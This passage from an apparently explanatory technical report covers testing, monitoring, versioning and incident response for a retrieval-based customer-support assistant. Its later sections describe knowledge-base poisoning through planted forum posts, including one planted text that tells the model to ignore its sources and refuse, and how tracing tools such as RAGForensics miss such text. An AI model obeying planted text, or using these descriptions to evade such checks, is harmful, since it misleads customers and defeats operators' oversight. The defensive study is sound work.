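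Providers can also interfere with these checks, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. This made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own interface. A dishonest host could recognise a stream of requests containing only "x" and send them to the original model. Varying the prompts makes this harder, but each new prompt needs its own reference answers.

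Faults that affect only some requests are the most serious gap. If a share m of requests goes to a faulty server, the answers follow

Q = (1 − m)P + mR

where R is the faulty server's distribution. In the early weeks of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, m was 0.008. A monitor that sent 24 requests a day would have had about an 18 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server even once, if every request were independent. A test based on averages needs about 1/m² times as many requests to detect such a mixture as to detect a complete switch, which is more than 15,000 times as many here. Looking for single odd replies would be more efficient than comparing averages, but only if the faulty server's replies are clearly unusual.

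Miao and colleagues can estimate m when a relay sends a constant share of requests to a substitute, and the estimate improves with more requests. They tested this only in simulations that drew on stored answers. A real fault may not affect a constant share of requests, and Anthropic's affected some users repeatedly and others not at all. The operator's monitor could then get correct answers all month while some customers repeatedly got bad ones, so those customers' complaints might be the only warning.

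## Testing an update before and during its release

The accounting company needs to run its own test questions after a change alarm and before any update it plans, such as a new model, a rewritten prompt or a new parser.

### Why one overall score isn't enough

In ordinary software, regression testing means rerunning old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, examined how to do this for hosted language models. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts and two datasets. They treated each pair of models as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of them, usually by more than 5 points.

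The same update can improve a model's accuracy with one prompt and reduce it with another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, accuracy on one dataset fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but rose by 4.1 points with a prompt that included two examples. An operator therefore has to test the new model with its own prompt.

Across all the updates, 10.9 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, the newer model nearly always got something wrong that the older one had got right. These regressions were unevenly spread, with toxic discussions making up 42.5 per cent of one dataset but 90 per cent of its regressions. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing each slice, or group of similar questions, separately.

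Their other dataset is even stronger evidence against relying on averages. Only 41 of its 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment non-toxic would have been 95.9 per cent accurate, better than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt they tried.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 can also lose particular skills. *ReCatcher* (2025) found that GPT-4o was up to 50 per cent worse than GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing imports in code.

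### Building the test set

The table shows a possible test set for the accounting company. The numbers are illustrative.

| Group | Examples | Questions | What counts as a pass | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent questions | Moving a licence, printing an invoice | 600, drawn at random from past questions | The answer contains the required facts | No significant fall from the current version |
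| Costly errors | Procedures that can delete records | 300 | Every required step is present and in order | No missing step |
| Refusals | Requests for another customer's data, and harmless requests that look similar | 150 of each | The assistant refuses only the harmful ones | No leaked data; at most three harmless requests refused |
| Output formats | Links, tables, data for the ticket system | 100 | A program can read the output | Every output valid |
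| Likely targets of attack | Support numbers, bank details, download addresses | 300 | The answer matches the company's own list | No wrong detail |

The questions that test refusals include harmless requests because an assistant that refused everything would otherwise pass. Each test question needs a link to the document that supports its answer, so that the software can flag the expected answer for a writer to check when the document changes. Without that check, the test may mark the assistant wrong for quoting an updated price.

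A perfect score on a small set of test questions is weak evidence that an assistant rarely fails. If it passes all 30 independent questions in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Passing all 300 in a larger test lowers that limit to about 1 per cent.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures in the test set and rerunning it after any change to the model, prompt or search ranking, and after major document updates. Some tests should be long conversations with pauses, because single questions would not reveal a fault like Claude Code's lost reasoning. The company should keep some questions hidden from the engineers who tune the prompt, because the engineers may otherwise gradually fit the prompt to the test.

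A small trial in *Test Before You Deploy* shows the value of testing formats separately. Researchers ran 25 prompts by hand on several Claude models, three to five times each. Database and login code stayed stable, but tasks that required JSON, a strict format that other programs read, often went wrong. One database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, under the same model name. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change to its infrastructure, but with so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

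### When the grader changes

A program can check a phone number or a data format exactly, but a person or another language model has to grade a written explanation. Grading all 1,600 answers by hand, at a minute each, would take almost 27 hours, so most operators will want an automated grader for at least some of the work.

The grader can change too. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same research papers by earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude versions and by 53 between the Gemini versions. Rerunning a version changed its verdict on at most five papers. If the accounting company's grader became this much stricter, the assistant's scores would drop sharply even if the assistant had not changed.

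A newer model isn't always a stricter grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score but wrote a different critique for each.

The remedy depends on how the new grader's scores differ from the old ones. If the new grader shifts all scores but keeps the answers in the same order, the operator can convert the old scores. If the order changes, the operator has to grade the old answers again. If nearly everything gets the same score, the operator shouldn't use the new grader. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test gradings to find out which case applies. They settled on the thresholds that separate the cases after seeing some of their results, but the rule then gave the expected diagnosis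 for two later pairs of graders.

Upgrading may also bring little benefit. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust improvement in grading between successive releases of the MiniMax models.

For a release test, the simplest protection is to have one grader mark the old and new answers in the same session, in random order and without knowing which version wrote them. For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The grader marks these repeatedly, and because the answers never change, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. When the grader was switched from one Gemini model to another, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was harder to identify because it could set off the alarm for the assistant first,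 but the method was still right in 110 of 120 runs.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the current assistant gets 95 per cent of frequent questions right, and the company wants to notice if an update lowers this to 92 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power, so that it catches four out of five such falls. If each version answers a different random set of questions, the number needed per version follows from a formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

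n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.92, and the values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The test therefore needs about 1,056 questions per version.

Asking both versions the same questions takes fewer, because it removes the luck of one version drawing an easier set. If 5 per cent of answers get worse and 2 per cent get better, then

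n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 603

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns about a shortcut that gives about half the number of questions needed. The shortcut multiplies a common calculator's result for separate groups by one minus the correlation between the two versions' results. In this example it gives about 293 questions, and a test of that size would detect the fall only half the time.

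The 603 questions also have to be independent. If the company writes ten versions of each of 60 questions, and results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 600 answers give about as much information as 109 independent ones. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error.

Asking each question several times reduces the noise from varying answers. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because that also changes the model's behaviour.

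Grading errors, by contrast, make a fall in accuracy harder to detect. If the grader rejects 5 per cent of right answers and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones, a real fall of 3 percentage points appears as 2.25, and the company needs at least 1.8 times as many questions to detect it.

Slices need many questions for the same reason. A slice of 50 questions can reliably reveal only a fall of about 17 points or more, if 2 per cent of its answers also improve. The company should therefore have large slices for the few subjects where errors do the most harm.

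*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding regressions with a limited testing budget. The software groups tests by how the system behaved on them, runs a few from each group on the new version, and predicts which groups have regressed. On software-repair tasks, it found regressed groups sooner than testing in random order would, but random order is a weak baseline. The method needs detailed logs of the system's steps, and a simple question-answering assistant has few steps to log.

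### Testing every night without constant false alarms

A test that runs every night with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate gives about 18 false alarms a year. The company could divide that rate by 365, but the paired test would then need about 1,660 questions a night to keep the same statistical power.

It takes less work to repeat a failed test immediately with new questions and raise an alarm only if it fails again. This reduces false alarms to 365 × 0.05², or about 0.9 a year, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real fall on any one night from 80 to 64 per cent.

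A betting test, the kind Li uses to monitor graders, lets evidence build up over several nights. Suppose the assistant normally gets 5 per cent of answers wrong and the company wants to notice a rise to 8 per cent. The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 after each wrong answer and by 0.92/0.95 ≈ 0.968 after each right one. If the error rate is still 5 per cent, the average multiplier is

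0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 ≈ 1

so the bet makes no profit on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often staff check it. If the error rate has risen to 8 per cent, the stake grows to 20 after roughly 370 questions, or about a week at 50 a night.

The stake shrinks while the assistant is working well, which delays a later alarm. Resetting it to 1 every month limits the delay and still gives at most 0.6 false alarms a year on average. The company must draw the questions at random from a large bank and know the normal error rate accurately. Ordinary tests give many more false alarms when they are repeated. Li found that rerunning one after every new result gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of trials in which nothing had changed.

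### Testing a data update through the search

A new model can change any answer, but a data update can change only the answers for which the search now returns different text. If the search returns the same passages as it did before the update, any difference in the answer comes from the model's normal variation. The company can therefore test the search before paying to generate any answers.

The nightly job builds the new index beside the live one, sends both the same fixed set of 2,000 probe questions, and compares the top five chunks each returns. With 0.8 per cent of chunks changed and the changes spread evenly, about 3.9 per cent of the probes (1 − 0.992⁵), or 79 questions, would retrieve at least one changed chunk. Only these need answers from both indexes. If 400 probes are affected one night, someone should find out whether the company revised a large part of its manual or a stranger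 flooded the forum with posts.

The software should flag any new chunk that displaces an established one, especially if a forum post displaces a page of the manual. It should also flag any chunk that appears for many unrelated questions. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) describes a free scanner for such chunks, which gave clearly different scores to clean and malicious content in a test on a million web documents. A useful overview page might also match many questions, so a person has to review the chunks the scanner flags.

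Different search results don't necessarily mean different answers. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, expanded a web index from one part to seven and kept the model and prompt fixed. On average, only 1.19 of the top eight documents stayed the same, but most answers kept their meaning. Ning and Li asked each of 400 questions twice on each index, then subtracted the normal variation:

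extra change = disagreement between indexes − disagreement between repeats on one index

This gave a difference of 10.25 percentage points (21.125 − 10.875). The share of answers that matched the reference fell by only 1.5 points, because 46 of 800 comparisons went from a match to a mismatch and 34 went the other way. Another 155 went from one non-matching answer to a different one, which the accuracy score couldn't show.

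Some of the changes were improvements. With the larger index, for example, the assistant correctly named the actor who played a television character, which it had failed to do before. A nightly update is far smaller than this expansion, and a second set of questions showed only 2.1 points of extra change, so the company should expect a much smaller effect. It should still compare the answers themselves as well as their average accuracy.

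Some tests of a changing knowledge base need no list of correct answers. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, alter documents in a known way and specify beforehand how each change should affect the answer. Adding an irrelevant page should leave the answer unchanged, a new price should appear in it, and removing the only source should make the assistant say that it has no answer. Across five datasets and more than 28,000 altered cases, the systems broke such rules between 4.9 and 10.2 per cent of the time. The accounting company could run similar tests on a copy of its index, for instance by deleting an old manual and checking that the assistant stops quoting it.

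### Why poison on a rare question passes the average

Suppose a poisoned forum post makes every answer about moving a licence for one discontinued edition wrong. Customers ask about this 20 times a day, which is 0.1 per cent of the traffic. The assistant's overall accuracy falls from 95 to about 94.9 per cent.

Twenty questions about the discontinued edition would reveal the problem immediately, but a random set of 600 questions has a 55 per cent chance of containing none about it. If normal variation makes 2 per cent of answers better and 2 per cent worse, detecting such a small fall in the average would take about 356,000 questions, nearly 18 days of the company's entire traffic.

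The company can write test questions from the new material to cover rare subjects that its prepared questions miss. If the forum supplies 400 new chunks in a night, then for each chunk, a language model can write three questions that the chunk would answer. The software sends these 1,200 questions to both indexes and flags changed answers about payments, contact details or deleting data. For the search to return a poisoned chunk, the attacker has to make it resemble the target question, so questions written from that chunk should also be close to the target.

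This proposal is untested, and it would work less well if the attacker hid one false sentence in a long, harmless post. The model that writes the questions also reads text from strangers, so it shouldn't have access to any tools. When the old index gives no answer and the new one does, a person has to judge whether the forum has filled a gap or someone has planted false information. Screening at intake still matters, because these tests begin only after the text has reached the new index.

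### Shadow running and staged rollout

Real customers ask questions that no test set contains. In shadow running, the company sends copies of their questions to the new version but shows customers only the current version's answers. Shadowing 5 per cent of traffic gives 1,000 comparisons a day. The new version must not be able to send emails or change accounts, or each action could happen twice. Shadow running can't show how customers would react to the new version's answers, and in a long conversation the customer's next message responds to the current version's answer.

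A staged rollout then releases the update to a small share of traffic, perhaps 1 per cent, followed by 5, 25 and 100. At 1 per cent, a fault that spoils every answer affects 200 questions a day instead of 20,000. Assigning whole customers to one version keeps their conversations consistent, but it makes the results less precise because answers to the same customer aren't independent.

The smallest stage of a release is good for catching crashes and obvious nonsense, but it reveals subtler problems slowly. Suppose users normally complain about 0.5 per cent of answers and the update doubles that rate. Detecting the rise takes roughly 2,000 to 3,000 answers, depending on the statistical test. An assistant that gives 20,000 answers a day would need 10 to 15 days to collect that many at 1 per cent of traffic, but only two or three days at 5 per cent.

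A waiting period before the next stage helps catch faults that take time to appear. Accounting customers ask different questions at the end of the month, so a trial from the 5th to the 12th would miss those questions however many answers it covered. The company can wait that long for a new model or prompt, but not for nightly data, because newer updates would pile up behind the one on trial and the company must remove a poisoned page at once. For those changes, it has to rely mainly on the search comparison to find faults before release.

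### Faults that affect only some requests

When the fault lies in the provider's servers, the operator can't stage the change and has to look for it from outside. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, the chance that 200 independent probes include at least one faulty request is

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

Raising the chance that at least one probe reaches a faulty server to 95 per cent takes 373 probes. The operator also has to recognise the fault in the answer. If a faulty server gives a visibly wrong answer only half the time, the chance that 200 probes reveal the fault falls to 55 per cent.

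These figures hold only if the provider assigns each request to a server separately. If it keeps one client on the same server, 200 probes from one account are effectively a single probe, with a 0.8 per cent chance of meeting the fault. Spreading them over 20 separately routed clients raises the chance to only 15 per cent. The operator should therefore probe from different accounts, connections and regions, where the provider's terms allow it.

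### Signals after release

Some faults will get through these tests, so the company has to keep checking for them once everyone has the update. The times in the table are estimates for a company that answers 20,000 questions a day.

| Signal | What it can reveal | When it arrives | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tool errors | Broken links, unreadable data, renamed tools | Within minutes | Wrong answers in the right format |
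| Refusals | A stricter model or filter | Within an hour or so for a large rise | Harmful requests the assistant now accepts |
| Answer length | Cut-off answers, a new style | Within hours | One missing step in a few answers |
| Cited sources | New posts replacing the manual, or one page appearing everywhere | The same day | False text in a trusted page |
| Ratings | Answers that annoy customers | Hours to days | Pleasant answers that are wrong |
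| Complaints and repeat contacts | Advice that failed in practice | Days to weeks | Customers who leave without complaining |

Detecting a rise in refusals from 2 to 4 per cent takes about 500 to 750 answers, which the assistant produces in less than an hour on average. The company should track each signal by subject as well as overall. For example, if the assistant drops the backup step from its licence answers, those answers get shorter, but the average length across all subjects barely changes.

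Ratings can be misleading, as they were in the GPT-4o trial. Complaints are better evidence of harm, but they may come late. A customer who skipped the backup may discover the loss only when she needs last year's accounts. Complaints can also be hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, as Anthropic found when users first reported that Claude Code had got worse.

### Deciding the release criteria in advance

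The company should write down its release conditions before it sees any results, because a team that has spent two months on an update will be tempted to explain away a bad score. *Test Before You Deploy* gives the example of a programming assistant that must pass more than 95 per cent of database tasks, produce every output in a valid format and write no code that fails a security check. The paper describes the thresholds in its own trial as intuitive. Such thresholds are still useful if a breach stops the release until someone has reviewed the breach and recorded the decision.

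Medical device makers in the United States already have a legal incentive to plan updates this way. A significant change to a device may need fresh authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the maker get specified changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol sets the performance that each change must reach, and the maker can't use the plan to release a change that falls short.

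These rules apply to an assistant only if it is a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended use. An assistant that tells patients how much insulin to take would almost certainly qualify, while one that books appointments normally wouldn't. A maker would find it hard to use a model alias under such a plan, because the provider could switch the alias to a model the plan doesn't cover.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. These include AI used to select job applicants, grade exams or assess a person's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. Here that would be the accounting company, not the host of its model.

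Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether adding documents to a knowledge base every night would count.

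In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Outside the public sector, a system on the market before its date is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date.

The accounting company's support assistant is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, so the company doesn't need a regulator to approve its release plan. That would no longer be true if the company used the same assistant to choose which job applicants to interview, even if it changed only the prompt.

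## Versioning, tracing a fault and restoring an earlier state

When a fault gets past the release tests, the accounting company needs to know exactly what was running when the assistant gave the bad answer. It also needs an earlier version that still works. Both depend on records the company has to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

### The manifest

A manifest records the exact version of every part of the assistant in use at a given time. The table shows one for the accounting company, with invented entries.

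| Part | Entry | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source snapshot | Documents as of 2 a.m. on 6 October 2026, with a hash of the full list | Recover the original pages, including ones since deleted |
| Parser and chunking rules | Parser 4.2.1, rules version 9 | Tell a damaged page from a false one |
| Embedding model | Dated version, 1,024 numbers per embedding; hashes of the question and document templates | Search the index with the model that built it |
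| Index | Index 412, five chunks per question | Repeat the search |
| System prompt | Version 37 and its hash | Find an unapproved edit |
| Tool definitions | Hash of each description, and the version of each tool the company runs | Find a tool that changed after approval |
| Model identifier | The name requested and the version the provider reported | Notice that an alias has moved |
| Settings | Effort, length limit and safety options, with defaults written out | Rule out a changed default |

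The company issues a new numbered manifest whenever an entry changes, which happens at least once a night. The log record for each answer then needs only the manifest's number, the time, the question, the answer, the provider's request number and the chunks.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) recommends logging the chunks, and its software saves the ranked search results, the subset included in the model's input, the full text of that input and each chunk's position in it. Recording the subset matters because software may drop lower-ranked results to save space, so the model may never have read a chunk that the search found. This logging needs no extra calls to the model.

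If each input is about 15,000 characters long, 20,000 answers a day produce roughly 300 MB of logs, or 27 GB over 90 days. Storage is cheap, but the logs contain whatever customers typed, so the company should restrict access and delete old entries on schedule. It must keep them long enough to investigate complaints about lost records, which may take weeks to arrive.

The manifest has no entry for the provider's serving software, because the company usually can't see which version is running. Two answers with the same manifest can therefore come from slightly different systems.

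### Why an index needs its own embedding model

Restoring last month's index while keeping this month's embedding model would break the search. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The old model places the licence question at (3, 4), the right chunk at (4, 3) and an unrelated chunk at (4, −3), so the question scores 0.96 with the right chunk and 0 with the unrelated one. The new model rotates every embedding a quarter-turn clockwise, which moves the question to (4, −3). If the company re-embeds the chunks with the new model, the scores stay the same. If it uses the old index instead, the question scores 0.28 with the right chunk and 1 with the unrelated one.

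Real models differ in less regular ways, but their embeddings are just as incompatible. If the two models produce lists of numbers of different lengths, the database normally rejects the search and staff notice immediately. If the lists are the same length, such as 1,024 numbers, the search runs without an error but returns the wrong chunks.

A snapshot has to include the chunks' text as well as their embeddings, because the provider may have retired the old embedding model by the time the company restores the snapshot. The saved embeddings are then useless for new questions, and the company has to embed the saved text again with a current model. The rebuilt index may rank some chunks differently, so staff should test it like any other update.

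### Snapshots and nightly differences

A snapshot is a saved, unalterable state of the knowledge base or index at one moment. At 1,024 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, a full copy of the company's embeddings takes

500,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 2 GB

while the 4,000 embeddings that change in a night take about 16 MB. Saving a full copy every night would use almost 750 GB a year. One full copy a month and a nightly record of differences would use about 30 GB, and restoring any night would mean applying at most 30 differences. The text adds perhaps half as much again, and the search structure adds more, but neither makes the total expensive.

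Each difference lists the chunks that the run added or replaced. It also needs a record of each deleted chunk, with the chunk's number and the time and reason it was deleted. The reason might be that the source deleted the page, a customer asked the company to erase personal data, or staff removed a false post. Without these records, the company can't tell which deletions to repeat after it restores an older copy.

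Snapshots also need protection from an intruder who has access to the live index. The company can store them under a separate account that accepts new files but blocks changes to existing ones until a set date, and keep their hashes somewhere else.

Version-control tools for data, such as DVC and lakeFS, can restore the exact files from an earlier version. Vector databases such as Qdrant and Weaviate can back up and restore a collection of embeddings. None of these tools can restore a hosted model that the provider has withdrawn.

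### Switching from one index to another

The nightly job already builds and tests the new index beside the live one, so staff can publish it just by directing searches to it. Qdrant, for example, lets an operator move a fixed name from one collection to another in a single step, so no search runs on a half-built index. The old index stays loaded for a week or two. If the new one is faulty, staff can switch back within seconds, whereas LinkedIn spent hours rebuilding its polluted index.

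If a release changed both the index and the embedding model, staff have to switch both together. The assistant's software should therefore load everything from the manifest, and staff should switch manifests rather than the index alone. A question already in progress has to finish on the manifest it started with, or the software could embed it with one model and search an index built with another.

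### The crossed replay test

Suppose customers report that the assistant has stopped telling them to back up their data folder before they move a licence. Since the last known good answers, the knowledge base has had several nightly updates and the company has moved to a newer model. Staff take 20 of the failing questions and ask each one ten times with each of the four combinations of old or new index and old or new model. They then count how many of the 800 answers leave out the backup step.

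The table shows possible results, as percentages of answers without the step.

| Old index, old model | New index, old model | Old index, new model | New index, new model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 3 | 90 | The data |
| 2 | 3 | 86 | 88 | The model |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 84 | The new data and new model together |
| 2 | 85 | 86 | 90 | Two separate faults |
| 87 | 88 | 86 | 89 | A part that all four share, or an older fault |

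One number separates the combined fault from the others:

I = (new index, new model − old index, new model) − (new index, old model − old index, old model)

In the first row, I is (90 − 3) − (88 − 2) = 1, so the new data does about the same damage with either model. In the third row, I is (84 − 5) − (4 − 2) = 77, so the data does harm only with the new model. This could happen if a forum post calls the backup step outdated and only the new model's answers reflect it. Going back to the old model would hide the problem, but the false post would remain in the data and could affect the next model.

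In the fourth row, I is −79. Undoing either change alone would barely help, and staff who undid only one might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

Staff should repeat each test because many faults are intermittent. If a fault affects 30 per cent of answers, a single test has a 70 per cent chance of missing it, but the chance that ten independent tests all miss it is only about 3 per cent. Staff should also run the tests of the four combinations in random order over the same few hours, so that a temporary fault at the provider affects them equally. If all four combinations give good answers, the cause may have been a serving fault that has since gone.

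Staff keep the prompt, tools and settings the same throughout this test. If the index and model aren't responsible, searching by halves is quicker than testing all 256 combinations of old and new versions of the manifest's eight parts. Staff restore the old versions of half the suspect parts, check whether the fault disappears, and then divide the half that contains the faulty part again. Three rounds are enough to find one faulty part among eight. The method can fail if the fault depends on two parts together, and staff must change the index and its embedding model together.

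If the data is responsible, the same approach can find the night the data went wrong. With 30 nightly snapshots, five tests are enough if the fault persisted once it appeared. Staff can often skip these tests by checking the log for the chunks the model read and the nightly differences for when each chunk was added.

### When the provider no longer serves the old model

Without the old model, staff can run only half of the crossed test. If the new model fails with both indexes, the data updates since the old index aren't the main cause. If it fails only with the new index, staff can't tell whether the new data causes the failure by itself or only in combination with the new model.

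The logs can fill part of the gap because they contain the old model's answers to real questions and the exact inputs that produced them. Staff can send those inputs to the new model and compare the two models' answers on the old data. They still lack the old model's answers on the new data.

For an approximation, the company can keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a fixed control. If the control also leaves out the backup step when it reads the new chunks, the new data itself is probably misleading. If the control includes the step, the result is less informative, because the control and the retired model may react differently to the same text. Another cloud provider may also still offer the retired version for a few months.

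The best time to prepare is during the notice period, while the old model is still available. Staff can run the whole test set several times on both models and save every answer with its input. If the new model is later found to be at fault, the company can't go back to the old one, so it has to change the prompt, add a check for the missing step or send those questions to a person.

### Tracing an answer to the documents behind it

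Once staff know that the data is responsible, they have to find every chunk that contributed. This can be hard, because deleting the five chunks in the log may let the next five poisoned ones take their place.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics, a system that traces a wrong answer to the poisoned texts behind it. The system takes a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, and retrieves the five texts closest to the question. A language model then judges whether each text encourages that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The system removes the texts it flags and repeats the search until it has found five that it considers harmless.

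The tracing method was tested on three attacks and three question sets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 per cent of texts correctly, and accuracy stayed high when the attacker planted 40 texts per question. It missed at most 3.2 per cent of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the clean ones. At that 2.7 per cent rate, tracing 100 complaints that each involve five clean chunks would wrongly flag 13 or 14 chunks, so a person should check the flagged chunks before deleting anything.

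In *Who Taught the Lie?*, the same group (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) later tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. After RAGForensics had removed everything it flagged, the attacks still worked between 55 and 97 per cent of the time. In one example, the planted text told the model to ignore its other sources and reply that it could not provide false or misleading information. The judging model treated this as an ordinary disclaimer and classified the text as harmless.

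Their newer system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's judgment. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. It gives the model one group at a time and stops when half of the groups tested so far have failed to produce the wrong answer. For example, it stops after two groups if five poisoned texts fill the first group, and after eight if 20 poisoned texts fill the first four.

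RAGOrigin then scores each text u in those groups:

score(u) = [similarity(u) + relevance(u) + influence(u)] / 3

Similarity is how close the text's embedding is to the question's. Relevance is how well a small model can predict the question from the text, and influence is how likely that model is to produce the wrong answer when given the text. The system puts the three measures on a common scale, averages them and sorts the texts into two clusters. It labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

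On the five main question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of clean texts and missed at most about 1 per cent of poisoned ones. It took about two seconds to trace each complaint, though on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. It also worked when the store held 16.7 million texts, when each question had between 5 and 50 poisoned texts, and when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question before the investigation. In the same paper, ContextCite, a more general tool for linking an answer to its sources, classified only 64 to 76 per cent of texts correctly.

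Neither system can trace an untargeted attack, in which the planted texts produce varying wrong answers instead of a single one. Collections of true but one-sided documents would probably also be hard to trace, because each document changes the answer only slightly and none contains a false claim.

RAGOrigin sorts texts into two clusters, and one always scores higher even if nobody has poisoned anything, so it needs a separate check for ordinary mistakes. It gives the model the question without any documents and, if the same wrong answer appears, attributes the error to the model. The check correctly identified 97 per cent of harmless errors in the tests. It would work less well for the accounting company because the model never learned its procedures. An outdated manual page could cause a wrong answer that the model would not give by itself, and RAGOrigin might then label the page as poison.

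An attacker can also exploit tracing by reporting a correct answer as wrong, so that the company deletes the documents used to produce it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify reports. They have not yet extended the method to longer conversations.

Deleting a whole chunk can also remove useful text, so Cui and Liu try to find the exact words responsible. Their software hides one chunk at a time from the logged input and runs the model again. After finding the chunk that affects the answer most, it does the same with the sentences in that chunk and then with phrases, and finally narrows down the most influential phrase by halves. In their example, an assistant says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Hiding a false "reference note" weakens the error most, and the software then traces the cause to part of one sentence. They report that, in tests with six models and five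 attacks, their method achieved the best balance between finding the right words and blaming too many.

Hiding one chunk at a time can mislead staff if several chunks carry the same false claim, because the others still produce the wrong answer. Giving the model each chunk alone avoids this but misses attacks that need two texts together, so staff should try both. For the missing backup step, they also need their own test of success, because these systems look for text that supports a wrong answer, and an omission may leave no such text to find.

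Other tracing research is less useful here. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes methods that trace outputs to a whole dataset, mainly to detect its unauthorised use. Little research covers repairing a knowledge base after an attack. Xu and colleagues list four defence papers about protecting or repairing the store itself, including the RAGForensics and RAGOrigin papers.

### The order of response

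Suppose the false forum post about the discontinued edition entered the knowledge base at 2 a.m. on 1 October, and staff found it on the morning of 10 October. They should first stop ingestion, because that night's update could bring in more posts from the same attacker or overwrite evidence. They can still add urgent security notices by hand.

Next, staff preserve the evidence. They copy the live index, the logs and any caches, and suspend the automatic deletion of old log entries. They also save the forum page with the account name and times, because the attacker may delete the post as soon as the assistant's answers change. If customers are still losing records, staff can switch indexes before they finish copying, as long as they keep the faulty index intact.

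They then switch to the last good state, which here is the index of 30 September. This loses ten nights of updates, or up to 40,000 chunks, so the company should treat it as temporary. If staff are sure only one chunk is false, blocking that chunk from search results is faster and loses nothing else. Restoring the older index is better when they don't yet know how much the attacker added.

Removing the poison means searching every place that may hold a copy:

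- the live, standby and test indexes, and the keyword index;
- saved answers and search results;
- notes in users' memories;
- support tickets and manual pages that quote the assistant;
- any tickets set aside for fine-tuning.

A hash search finds only exact copies, so staff also need to look for similar wording. Cui and Liu warn that a short poisoned passage left in place may work again after the company divides its documents differently. Staff should mark affected snapshots as contaminated instead of editing them, then build a clean index from the current documents. They should repeat the failing questions on the new index before the company uses it.

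The next job is to correct the answers that customers have already received. At 20 affected answers a day, nine undetected days leave

9 × 20 = 180 answers to correct

and every further day adds 20. The log may list more than 180, because the model doesn't always adopt a claim that it reads. If the search returned the false chunk 25 times a day, staff would find 225 answers and have to read them all, which takes seven and a half hours at two minutes each. If the log didn't record chunks, they might have to check every answer about licences. At 200 a day, that would be 1,800 answers and 60 hours of work.

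Staff should contact the most recent customers first because they are the least likely to have followed the advice yet. The message should give the correct steps and explain what to do if records are already missing. Some users may have asked questions without logging in, so the company also needs a public notice.

Finally, staff close the route the attacker used. They might block the account, review everything else it posted and add the missing deletion check. They also add the failing questions to the release tests before the nightly run starts again.

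### What a restored snapshot can bring back

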